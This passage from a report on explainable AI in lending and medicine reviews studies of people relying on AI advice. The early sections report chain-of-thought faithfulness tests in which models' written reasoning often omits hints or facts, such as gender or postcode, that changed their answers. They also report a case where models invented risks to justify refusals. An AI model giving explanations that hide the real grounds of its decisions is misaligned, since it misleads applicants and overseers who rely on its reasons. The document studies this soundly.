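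Luo and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with an experiment on GPT-3.5, an older model. Asked repeatedly to choose a nurse, it chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills but never gender. One credited the older woman with more life and work experience, and a reader who saw only that explanation would have had no reason to question it.

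Most research on omitted reasons uses a test that grew out of work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues found that such hints changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran the test on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

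Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These models produce working text before an answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so even the highest rates are less reassuring for an officer, who would normally see the answer. Several developers now show users only a summary of the working text.

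*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may just be incomplete, since any short text leaves things out. The paper reports a test that generated many explanations for the same question. In nearly 90% of cases, one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in formatting or metadata. The objection is fair to the models but does little for the applicant, who gets only one letter. That letter may leave out the postcode, which is the fact most worth disputing.

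Newer and larger models may do better. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. But a capable model may not need written reasoning to reach a refusal based on a few financial facts.

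#### Good reasons that did no work

The quality of a model's reasons is poor evidence that it used them to reach its answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and on the clinical reasoning they gave for them. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85, which the paper interprets as ruling out superficial pattern-matching. But a model that chose the right diagnosis first and then wrote a good argument for it would produce the same correlation.

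To tell these apart, someone has to intervene. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues that removed individual steps from models' reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. Only about a tenth of the steps made a difference on their own, and removing a step improved the predictions about as often as it harmed them. Some of the other steps may have mattered in combination, as income and debt do in the loan example. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 medical exam questions, found that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A doctor therefore can't take a model's record of correct answers as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

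Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the decision to fit the reasons. A second language model finds the facts that the explanation did not credit and deletes them from the file, and the first model decides again. In tests with hints, the correlation between a fact's real influence and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. If a refusal letter cited only debt and income, the second model would delete the postcode from the file, and the first would decide again and might no longer refuse.

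The procedure can delete evidence that matters to an individual decision. If the applicant sent proof that a large debt will be cleared next month and the model's first explanation ignored it, the procedure would delete the proof and the second decision could not take it into account. A person would have to review the deletions. The procedure also leaves unsound reasons in place, and a fact that stays in the file, such as the name of a school, can stand in for one that was removed.

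### Prose written from another system's results

If a separate model scores the applicant and a language model only describes that model's SHAP values, an evaluator can check the description against the numbers. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) did this in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* for 400 adverse decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models received each person's file and the three features with the largest attributions. The table shows how often the language models correctly reported each feature's value, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its rank.

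| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each text covered three features, and GPT-4o mini reversed the direction of nearly one reason per text on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this error about once in every 24 texts.

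In most of the reversals, the language model presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the text gave the right direction of effect for the most important feature in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's. Hiding the employee's gender from the language model would not fix this, because the error came from the years of experience.

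Some errors arose because the language models were asked for reasons that the material did not contain. For a third of the students, all three features had counted in their favour. Two of the models then made up risks, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A better set-up would supply more features or let the explanation state that the listed facts do not explain the decision.

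*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check in which a language model extracts each value, direction and rank from the text, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar extractor, which was fully correct on 94 of the 100 texts they checked by hand. A lender that wants fewer errors could have software put the figures into fixed sentences, though its letters would be duller.

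Such a check does not cover what the language model adds. GPT-4o mini explained the role of experience by writing that it "correlates with stability and commitment", but SHAP values don't show why a feature matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6's text for a refused borrower compares a 48-month loan with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, a figure the researchers had supplied separately. Unless the SHAP calculation also used approved applicants as its reference, the text combines an attribution measured against one baseline with a comparison against another.

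#### When the decision follows written rules

Benefits decisions often follow exact rules, so a computer can list every reason for a denial. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain denials under rules for food aid, public housing, student aid and computer access. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred them from public housing. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but a family that acted on it would be denied again.

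In 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons, the most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts that changing them would reverse the decision. The smallest models did so in 23% to 70%. When there were four or more independent reasons, even the most capable group averaged 84%. All the weaker models did better when asked for every rule that applied. Arunkumar V concludes that agencies should build explanations from the decision rules themselves, which they already have.

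#### What the prose does to its readers

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from SHAP, LIME and other tools, with and without accompanying text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised their sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. The experiment did not test whether they had understood the charts correctly. There is some evidence that such text can also improve actual understanding. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite earlier work in which people who read prose versions of SHAP values did much better on questions about the model's reasoning.

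Their own experiment, with 320 people, was less encouraging. A language model predicted students' grades and adults' incomes and explained its own predictions. Neutrally worded explanations led people to follow the predictions more often. Much of the increase seemed to come from people following wrong predictions, though that part of the analysis was exploratory.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that a placebo text raised readers' confidence as much as a real explanation did. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the result is only a reason to run the same control with loan officers. If officers trust a placebo as much as an accurate explanation, their trust is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

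### Looking inside the language model

Researchers can try to trace how a language model computed an answer instead of relying on what it writes. The model's raw internal activity is very hard to read because each component can take part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate parts of the model using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a mention of debt.

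*WASD* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Circuit Tracer uses such features to build a replacement model that approximates the original, then produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses these graphs to check written reasoning. It describes the nodes as the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. The weight of a link depends on how active the source feature is and how strongly it influences the next node. For a loan refusal, a graph might show a path from the applicant's postcode, through a feature for poor neighbourhoods, to the word "refuse".

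That would be valuable evidence if the written reasons mentioned only debt, but it would still be several steps from a finding about the applicant. The graph describes an approximation of the model. People have to decide what each feature means, and in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) human experts also derived the final circuit from the graph. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which builds its graphs by a different method, calls its explanations incomplete. Nobody can compute the model's output from one of that paper's graphs alone, and the link weights can be inaccurate measures of how much one part affects another.

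Internal analysis has been more useful for finding patterns across many cases. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction in several models' internal activity that tracked a person's expertise. Strengthening or weakening it changed the models' hiring decisions. The internal signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups, which tests of the decisions alone would have missed because hiring rates showed no significant difference.

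A caseworker could not rely on an attribution graph as grounds for a decision. Reading one takes specialist skill, and making one requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have. A specialist could use the graph to decide what to test. If it suggests that the postcode affected the output, the specialist can rerun the case a few times with a different postcode, and the caseworker can explain the result to the applicant without mentioning the graph.

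### Officials who also give reasons afterwards

Evidence from lending gives some support to the double-standard objection, that the reasons human officials give may not be the real ones either. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of American mortgage records from 2018 to 2021, which found that lenders gave applicants of colour different reasons than comparable White applicants, and gave them "Other" more often. So the reasons institutions already give are not a reliable standard for judging a language model's. The experiments above did not put loan officers through the same tests, so they cannot show whether loan officers or language models give more faithful reasons.

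But giving reasons after a decision can be useful when the person giving them can change the decision. An officer who looks for a good reason to refuse a loan and finds none can approve it. The language models that wrote to the students couldn't change the decisions, and they invented risks when they had no good reason to give. An officer's reasons also create an expectation about the next case. If debt was decisive on Monday, a colleague can ask why a similar applicant got a loan on Tuesday. A language model's stated reasons don't commit it to treating similar cases alike, and *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models' diagnostic reasoning was inconsistent across clinically similar cases.

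The comparison with people is strongest when the officer treats the language model's text as a draft. The officer checks each fact against the file and each reason against the lender's policy, and refuses the loan only if those reasons would be enough without the recommendation. The reasons are then the officer's own, even if a language model drafted them. Having the officer record a provisional view before reading the text would be prudent, given how readily people in Marusich and colleagues' experiment followed predictions that came with explanations.

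Even careful officers can miss bias in the language model's recommendations. Suppose it recommends refusing indebted applicants from some neighbourhoods but not equally indebted applicants from others. An officer could find a sound reason in every file marked for refusal and never see the files of people with the same debts who got loans. To find the pattern, the lender has to compare the two groups or change the neighbourhood in each file, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

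## Testing whether implementers judge better with the tool

A loan officer can correctly understand a true explanation of a score and still decide no better than with the score alone. The officer may decide worse if a tidy list of reasons makes the file seem not worth reading. Evaluators therefore have to compare the decisions of people who have the tool with those of similar people who don't to find out whether it helps.

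### What counts as better judgement

An officer who judges on evidence follows the model when it is right, overrides it when it is wrong, and gives proper weight to facts it never received. Evaluators can measure this on cases where they already know the right answer. Each decision then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Officer follows the model | Officer overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
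| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Corrected mistake |

Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. If a model is right three times in four, people who overrule it roughly at random will become more accurate just by following it more often. A trial should therefore report both how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. A tool that helps people tell good advice from bad raises at least one of these rates without lowering the other, while a tool that is merely persuasive raises the first and lowers the second.

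To test how implementers use facts the model never received, an experiment needs cases that contain them, for example an applicant with proof that a large debt will be cleared next month. Few published experiments include cases like this. Usually everything relevant is on the screen, and the model has already used it.

### What an explanation could add and what it does add

A disappointing trial can mean that the explanation was poor, that people ignored it, or that they had little left to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to separate these possibilities using decision theory. The evaluator specifies the possible actions, the unknown fact that makes an action right or wrong, and a utility u(a, s), which is the value of taking action a when the truth is s. The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each kind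 of case turns out each way:

R_X = average over cases x of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | x)]

Here x is everything the officer can see about a case. R₀ is the best average anyone can achieve by treating every case alike. R_H is the best the ideal decision-maker could do knowing only what officers decided without the explanation. B is the average that real officers achieve. The framework defines three quantities:

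- **Theoretic value** = R_X − R₀. This is the most anyone could gain by telling cases apart.
- **Human-complementary value** = R_X − R_H. This is the part of that gain that officers' existing decisions do not already capture.
- **Behavioural value** = B with the explanation − B without it. This is the measured effect of showing it, which requires assigning officers to the two groups at random.

Suppose a lender once approved 100 applicants regardless of their scores, so it knows who repaid. The third group's proof was in the file but was not an input to the model.

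| Applicants | Number | Repaid | Defaulted | Model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 | 45 | 5 | Approve |
| Low score, nothing unusual in the file | 30 | 3 | 27 | Refuse |
| Low score, proof that a large debt will soon be cleared | 20 | 12 | 8 | Refuse |

Each correct decision counts as 1. Approving everybody gets 60 right. The best use of the files is to approve the first and third groups and refuse the second, which gets 45 + 27 + 12 = 84 right. The theoretic value is therefore 84 − 60 = 24 correct decisions per hundred. The model alone gets 80 right.

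Officers who see the files and the scores, but no explanation, approve everyone with a high score and override 10 of the 50 refusals. Only 3 of those 10 applicants repaid, so the officers get 76 right. An ideal decision-maker who knew only their decisions could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 84 − 76 = 8. Other officers, chosen at random to see the explanation as well, get 78 right. The behavioural value is therefore 78 − 76 = 2, a quarter of the human-complementary value.

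Even that gain of 2 could be good or bad. The officers with the explanation might have overridden 10 refusals again but chosen better, with 4 of the 10 applicants repaying. Or they might have deferred more to the model and overridden only 4 refusals, with 1 of the 4 applicants repaying. Either way, they get 78 decisions right. But the model refused 15 people who would have repaid, and the officers who deferred more approved only one of them, whereas officers without the tool approved three.

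#### Why an ideal reader would not need the tool

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the model's inputs and output doesn't help an ideal decision-maker, who could already extract everything relevant from the case. Such an explanation can therefore help only people who don't use all the information they have.

That describes every officer, since none knows exactly how often each kind of applicant repays. The tool cannot show that a debt is about to be cleared, but it can show that the score counted the debt in full. An officer who learns this can treat proof that the debt will soon be cleared as new evidence without counting it twice.

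The evaluator can also use the framework to test whether officers know things that the records leave out, by checking whether adding the officers' decisions to the model's inputs improves the best achievable predictions. If it does, the officers have such knowledge, and a tool that makes them defer more to the model may keep it out of their decisions.

This framework measures only how much an explanation improves decisions, so an explanation with a low value can still be useful. It might change none of an officer's decisions and still supply a reason that the applicant is owed.

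#### What the framework found in practice

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a confidence interval that overlapped the other two. People were poor at this task without help, so there was plenty of room for improvement, but much of the improvement may have been unrelated to the content of the explanations.

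In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Across two datasets and four types of explanation, the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. People's own decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations, so the researchers could have predicted the result by first testing people without explanations.

Their medical example was the decision whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scored 1 if it found disease and 0 if it was needless, while not ordering one scored 0.5. Making full use of the patient data could add about 0.12 to the average score, a quarter of the baseline. LIME, SHAP and examples of similar patients each added little to the existing decisions, though the researchers had generated those decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports instead of observing doctors. They also applied the framework to an audit for toxic training data, using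 a language model in place of the human auditor. The useful information levelled off after three internal features, but the auditor's accuracy kept rising up to five features, where it was 4 points higher than with no explanation.

### Early experiments on catching mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Because the coefficients were the model itself, an unfaithful explanation could not have affected the result.

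People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at predicting its output. They were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. The model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not.

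In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. A loan officer studying a chart of attributions might likewise miss a strange entry in the file.

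People with expertise in machine learning made similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model, one of two tools, and a dataset with six common problems. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly. The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants noticed. One saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

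In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered their confidence in the model but not in the explanations, and on average they still considered the model ready for use. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect professionals from a biased model. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 231 saw only the model's predictions, and 226 also saw explanations in the form of images marking the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided. Healthcare Dive reported that a standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on their own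 and by 4.4 with explanations.

With a systematically biased model, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the explanations gave no clear protection. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A clinician who sees that the model relied on the wrong part of an image still has to infer that its diagnosis is unreliable and work out a better one.

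### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Two recent experiments used loan applications. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, assigned 288 people to one of six conditions: no AI, AI predictions alone, or predictions with similar cases, Shapley values, rules or counterfactuals. Each person judged eight applications after eight practice rounds with feedback. No type of explanation raised accuracy significantly at the researchers' threshold of 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by Shapley values (p = 0.035). The model's stated confidence did clearly change behaviour, as people followed confident predictions much more often.

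In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 participants judge each application alone before seeing the AI's advice. Some could explore a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, while others could ask for the same explanations in a conversation. The conversation led to somewhat more understanding and trust than the dashboard, but people over-relied on the AI with both. Over-reliance was worse when a language model powered the conversation. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do.

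The next two studies report both rates a trial needs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

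| Task and addition to the AI's advice | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Cars: separate verdicts from photos and specifications | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Logic questions: explanation by a language model | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

For the logic questions, overriding counted only if the person also chose the right answer.

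The written explanations for cars raised overall accuracy by 2.9 points, but almost entirely because people agreed with the AI more. This helped because under-reliance had been the more common error. Across the whole experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%. With two options, following the model more often raises accuracy if the model is right in more than half of the cases where people would otherwise have overridden it. Here it was right in about two thirds of them. With a worse model, the same explanations could have lowered accuracy.

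Agreement between the AI's two separate verdicts can persuade people even when it isn't a sign of greater accuracy. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts agree still cut the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, while seeing them disagree made no difference.

Explanations helped most with the logic questions. People who saw the language model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers, and they did better than the AI alone. Each group had only 20 people, but the effect was large. When Cohen and colleagues gave 100 other people visual puzzles, no form of explanation helped more than the AI's answer alone. One likely reason is that a reader can check an argument about a short text line by line. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point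 about the cars, where the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but gave no further evidence about the car. A loan officer can check the file to see whether the £12,000 debt the model used is correct, but not whether an attribution of −0.10 is.

#### Clinicians

Studies of professionals have found smaller benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found that clinicians considered the support useful, but it had limited impact on their diagnoses of genetic syndromes.

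Over-reliance is common among clinicians too. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% when the AI's advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was wrong. The dermatologists had up to 50 years' experience, and the AI's effect did not differ significantly between early-career and established doctors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three of those 11 still reported some over-reliance or related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

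#### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

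The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This seems to conflict with the team's 2024 analysis of mostly older systems, where Guo and colleagues report that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. But the new finding, which Vaccaro and colleagues call exploratory, comes from comparing different studies, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Randomised comparisons within a single study are better evidence of what an explanation adds, and most of those described above found that it added little.

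### Why confidence and satisfaction are poor evidence

Asking officers whether they like a tool is much easier than scoring their decisions, but the answers can mislead. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation, even though their accuracy didn't improve at that stage.

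A lender that chose tools by users' ratings could also reject the most promising one. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than Shapley values, although counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy. In the logic experiment, however, the explanations that people liked best also helped them most, but the researchers could know this only because they had measured performance as well.

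High ratings may be a warning sign. He et al. found that people who felt they understood the AI and trusted it tended to rely on it more, whether or not that reliance was warranted.

### Whether laboratory tasks resemble casework

Most participants in these experiments were not loan officers. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of approving loans at 1.83 out of 5, and they earned an extra 12p for each correct decision. They never met an applicant, and nobody could appeal. These are reasons to doubt that their behaviour predicts how an officer with ten years' experience would behave when they have to explain the refusal in person.

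Experiments on crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, may understate what professionals would gain from AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from it than other participants did. But in the studies of data scientists and clinicians, professionals made the same kinds of mistake, though mostly on written or recorded cases and without consequences for patients.

Errors can also be harder to notice in real work than in experiments. In many of the experiments above, the AI was wrong in at least a quarter of cases, so alert participants had plenty of chances to notice. If a lender's model is wrong once in 50 files, officers may stop looking for errors. They also rarely find out which of their refusals were mistaken. But an officer who expects the applicant to argue may read the file more carefully.

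The most serious gap in testing is officers' use of facts the model did not have, which is the main reason to keep a person in the process. When an experiment puts all the evidence on the screen, participants have nothing to add, so deferring to the model may look wiser than it would be in a real office.

A lender can fill this gap by running its own trial on closed cases with known outcomes, including some with letters or documents that the model never received. It can randomly assign officers to see the score alone or the score with the tool. A third group could see deliberately wrong explanations, as clinicians did in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, where researchers shuffled the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If officers do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the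 content of the explanations isn't helping them.

Even with 3,840 decisions by 240 people, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 percentage points or more. A trial with 20 officers judging a few files each could miss a useful improvement or a harmful decline in their judgment, so finding no difference in such a small trial would not show that the tool is safe.

### Whether training changes the result

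Explaining how a tool works is not enough to ensure that users understand its output. Kaur and colleagues gave every data scientist in their study a tutorial covering the mathematics and the charts, but few could then accurately describe what the charts showed.

Training people on the model's limits seems to work better. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes research by Chiang and Yin in which people who received this training relied on models that performed well and held back when the output was uncertain or flawed. A lender should therefore not judge its training by whether officers trust the model more afterwards. Good training may well lower their trust in some cases, such as when an applicant is unlike those in the model's training data.

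Officers may also need some basic knowledge before explanations help them. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) showed HR managers a recruitment system with and without explanations. Explanations improved the ratings given by managers with at least moderate AI literacy, but did not significantly improve those given by managers with little. These ratings don't show that the more literate managers chose better candidates. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism had an accuracy of 62.5% when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The effect of a wrong suggestion depended on whether they had finished their professional training.

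Changing the procedure may achieve more than a course. In the apartment experiments, people missed fewer of the model's large mistakes when they estimated the price first or were warned about an unusual case. Mishra and colleagues cite similar results for "cognitive forcing", which means designing the process to make people think before they accept advice. It reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. A lender could ask officers for a provisional decision first and flag unusual files automatically.

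Neither step teaches officers which of their overrides were mistakes. They need to practice on closed cases with known outcomes to learn this. These cases should include both wrongful refusals they ought to have caught and correct refusals they were tempted to overturn, since an officer who sees only the model's failures may learn to distrust all its outputs.

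## How much understanding is enough for the affected person

An officer who has judged an application well must still explain the result in a way the applicant can use. Leslie asks for sufficient understanding but does not say how much that is. It must be less than complete understanding, which nobody has of an opaque model, and more than knowing that the loan was refused. Several standards in between look reasonable, but each leaves something out, as the example of the refused loan shows.

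### Five possible standards

Knowing which facts counted may not be enough for an applicant to notice a mistake. Suppose the officer says, correctly, that low income and high debt both lowered the score. The lender's file puts the debt at £12,000, but the applicant owes £9,000. The applicant would also call £9,000 a high debt, so they have no reason to suspect an error.

A list of facts can also be too short. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) disputes the common view that shorter explanations are better, because a good explanation should support more inferences. In its example, Bob finds some of his milk gone and knows that Charlie, Dana or both drank it. If both did, "Charlie drank it" explains the missing milk, but Bob still can't tell whether Dana drank any. Similarly, "Your debt was too high" omits that the refusal also depended on income.

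Answering what-if questions requires more understanding. An applicant who has seen all four scores from the lender's comparison (0.60, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.42) can say what would have happened with less debt, more income or both. They may still not know why the lender treats their debt and income as signs of risk, or why it sets the cutoff at 0.50.

The officer could give the general rule and show how it applies. People with low incomes and high debts miss payments more often, the score reflects this, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.50. The applicant could then follow the reasoning from the rule to the refusal. But they may conclude that the lender knows they would default, when the rule describes a group and many of its members might have repaid.

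That is a reason to tell applicants how uncertain the output is, and Guo and colleagues give another. Someone who knows nothing about a model has no basis for judging its prediction or an explanation of it, so an explanation can improve their decisions only if it includes something like the probability that the prediction is correct. Most applicants are in this position. Suppose the lender reports that 30 of every 100 past borrowers with scores near 0.42 fell seriously behind. The applicant now knows that most such borrowers did not, but still doesn't know whether they would have fallen behind themselves or what to do about the refusal.

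The remaining standard is that the applicant can decide what to do next. A letter that says "Reduce your debt to £4,000 and apply again in a year" meets it. But if the applicant's income rises in the meantime, they cannot tell whether the advice still holds. If the debt on file belongs to someone else, they could spend a year trying to resolve an error that a phone call would have corrected.

None of the five is enough alone. The ability to decide what to do next comes closest because it concerns what the applicant can do with their understanding, but they must be able to choose between possible steps for true reasons. How much they need of the other four depends on the choice they face.

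### Purpose and stakes

Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should aim to help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what they could change to get a different result. Correcting an error is worth listing separately from contesting a decision, because it can require much less knowledge.

| What the applicant wants to do | What they need to know | What they can do without |
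|---|---|---|
| Accept the result and move on | The main reasons, and that someone has checked the file | Scores for other combinations |
| Correct an error | The figures the lender used, and which of them mattered | The reason for the 0.50 threshold |
| Challenge the decision | The rule, how the lender applied it and where it may not fit them | Advice on future applications |
| Apply again | Which changes would be enough, and how long the advice will hold | How the lender tested the model |

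The first account must include at least the figures used, the main reasons and the name of someone to ask, because applicants need this information to choose a purpose. An applicant who is ready to accept the refusal, for example, might want to correct the file instead if they saw the debt figure. Asking applicants for their purpose and then telling them only what the row for that purpose requires would therefore be a mistake.

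Stakes matter too. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) note in *Algorithmic decision-making* that people often say only high-stakes decisions create a right to an explanation. It seems right that a lender should take more trouble explaining a refused mortgage than a refused £100 overdraft, but higher stakes do not always make people want more explanation.

### What the citizens' jurors chose

The best evidence on this comes from two citizens' juries described in the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*. The ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries to inform the guidance the ICO was writing with the Alan Turing Institute. In February 2019, 18 people in Coventry and 18 in Manchester spent five days on the subject. The organisers chose jurors who matched England's population by gender, age, ethnicity and education, and who held a range of views on AI.

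The jurors heard two days of expert evidence and then considered four scenarios. In each, an organisation could choose a system that was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation, one that was 85% accurate and gave a partial explanation, or one that was 95% accurate and gave none.

| Scenario | What most jurors preferred |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 95% accurate, no explanation |
| Matching kidneys to transplant patients | 95% accurate, no explanation |
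| Shortlisting job candidates | 75% or 85% accurate, with an explanation |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 75% or 85% accurate, with an explanation |

No juror thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context. Only one juror wanted them explained where a human would not normally explain a decision.

The juries' reasons largely concerned what people could do with an explanation. A stroke patient needs a fast and correct diagnosis and cannot change the facts behind it. A rejected job candidate can use an explanation to check whether the reason was correct, do better next time or look for bias. The juries did not consider loans, but a refused loan is more like the job rejection, because the applicant can change some of the facts and dispute others.

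The juries showed what informed members of the public valued, but not how much they would have understood, because nobody gave jurors explanations of their own cases and tested their understanding. The choice was also artificial because jurors had to give up 20 points of accuracy to get a full explanation. The organisers acknowledged that some experts reject this trade-off. A juror who chose the 95% system for strokes might still have wanted an explanation if it didn't reduce accuracy.

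Some jurors thought explanations might be too complex, or might arrive when people were in no state to take them in. The ICO inferred that some people may prefer to delegate understanding to someone else, and may want different information, such as how the organisation checked the system. It suggested listing the types of explanation. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises the list in the eventual guidance: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data behind it, its fairness, the system's safety and performance, and its impact. A stroke patient might care only about performance, while the loan applicant probably needs the reasons and the data first.

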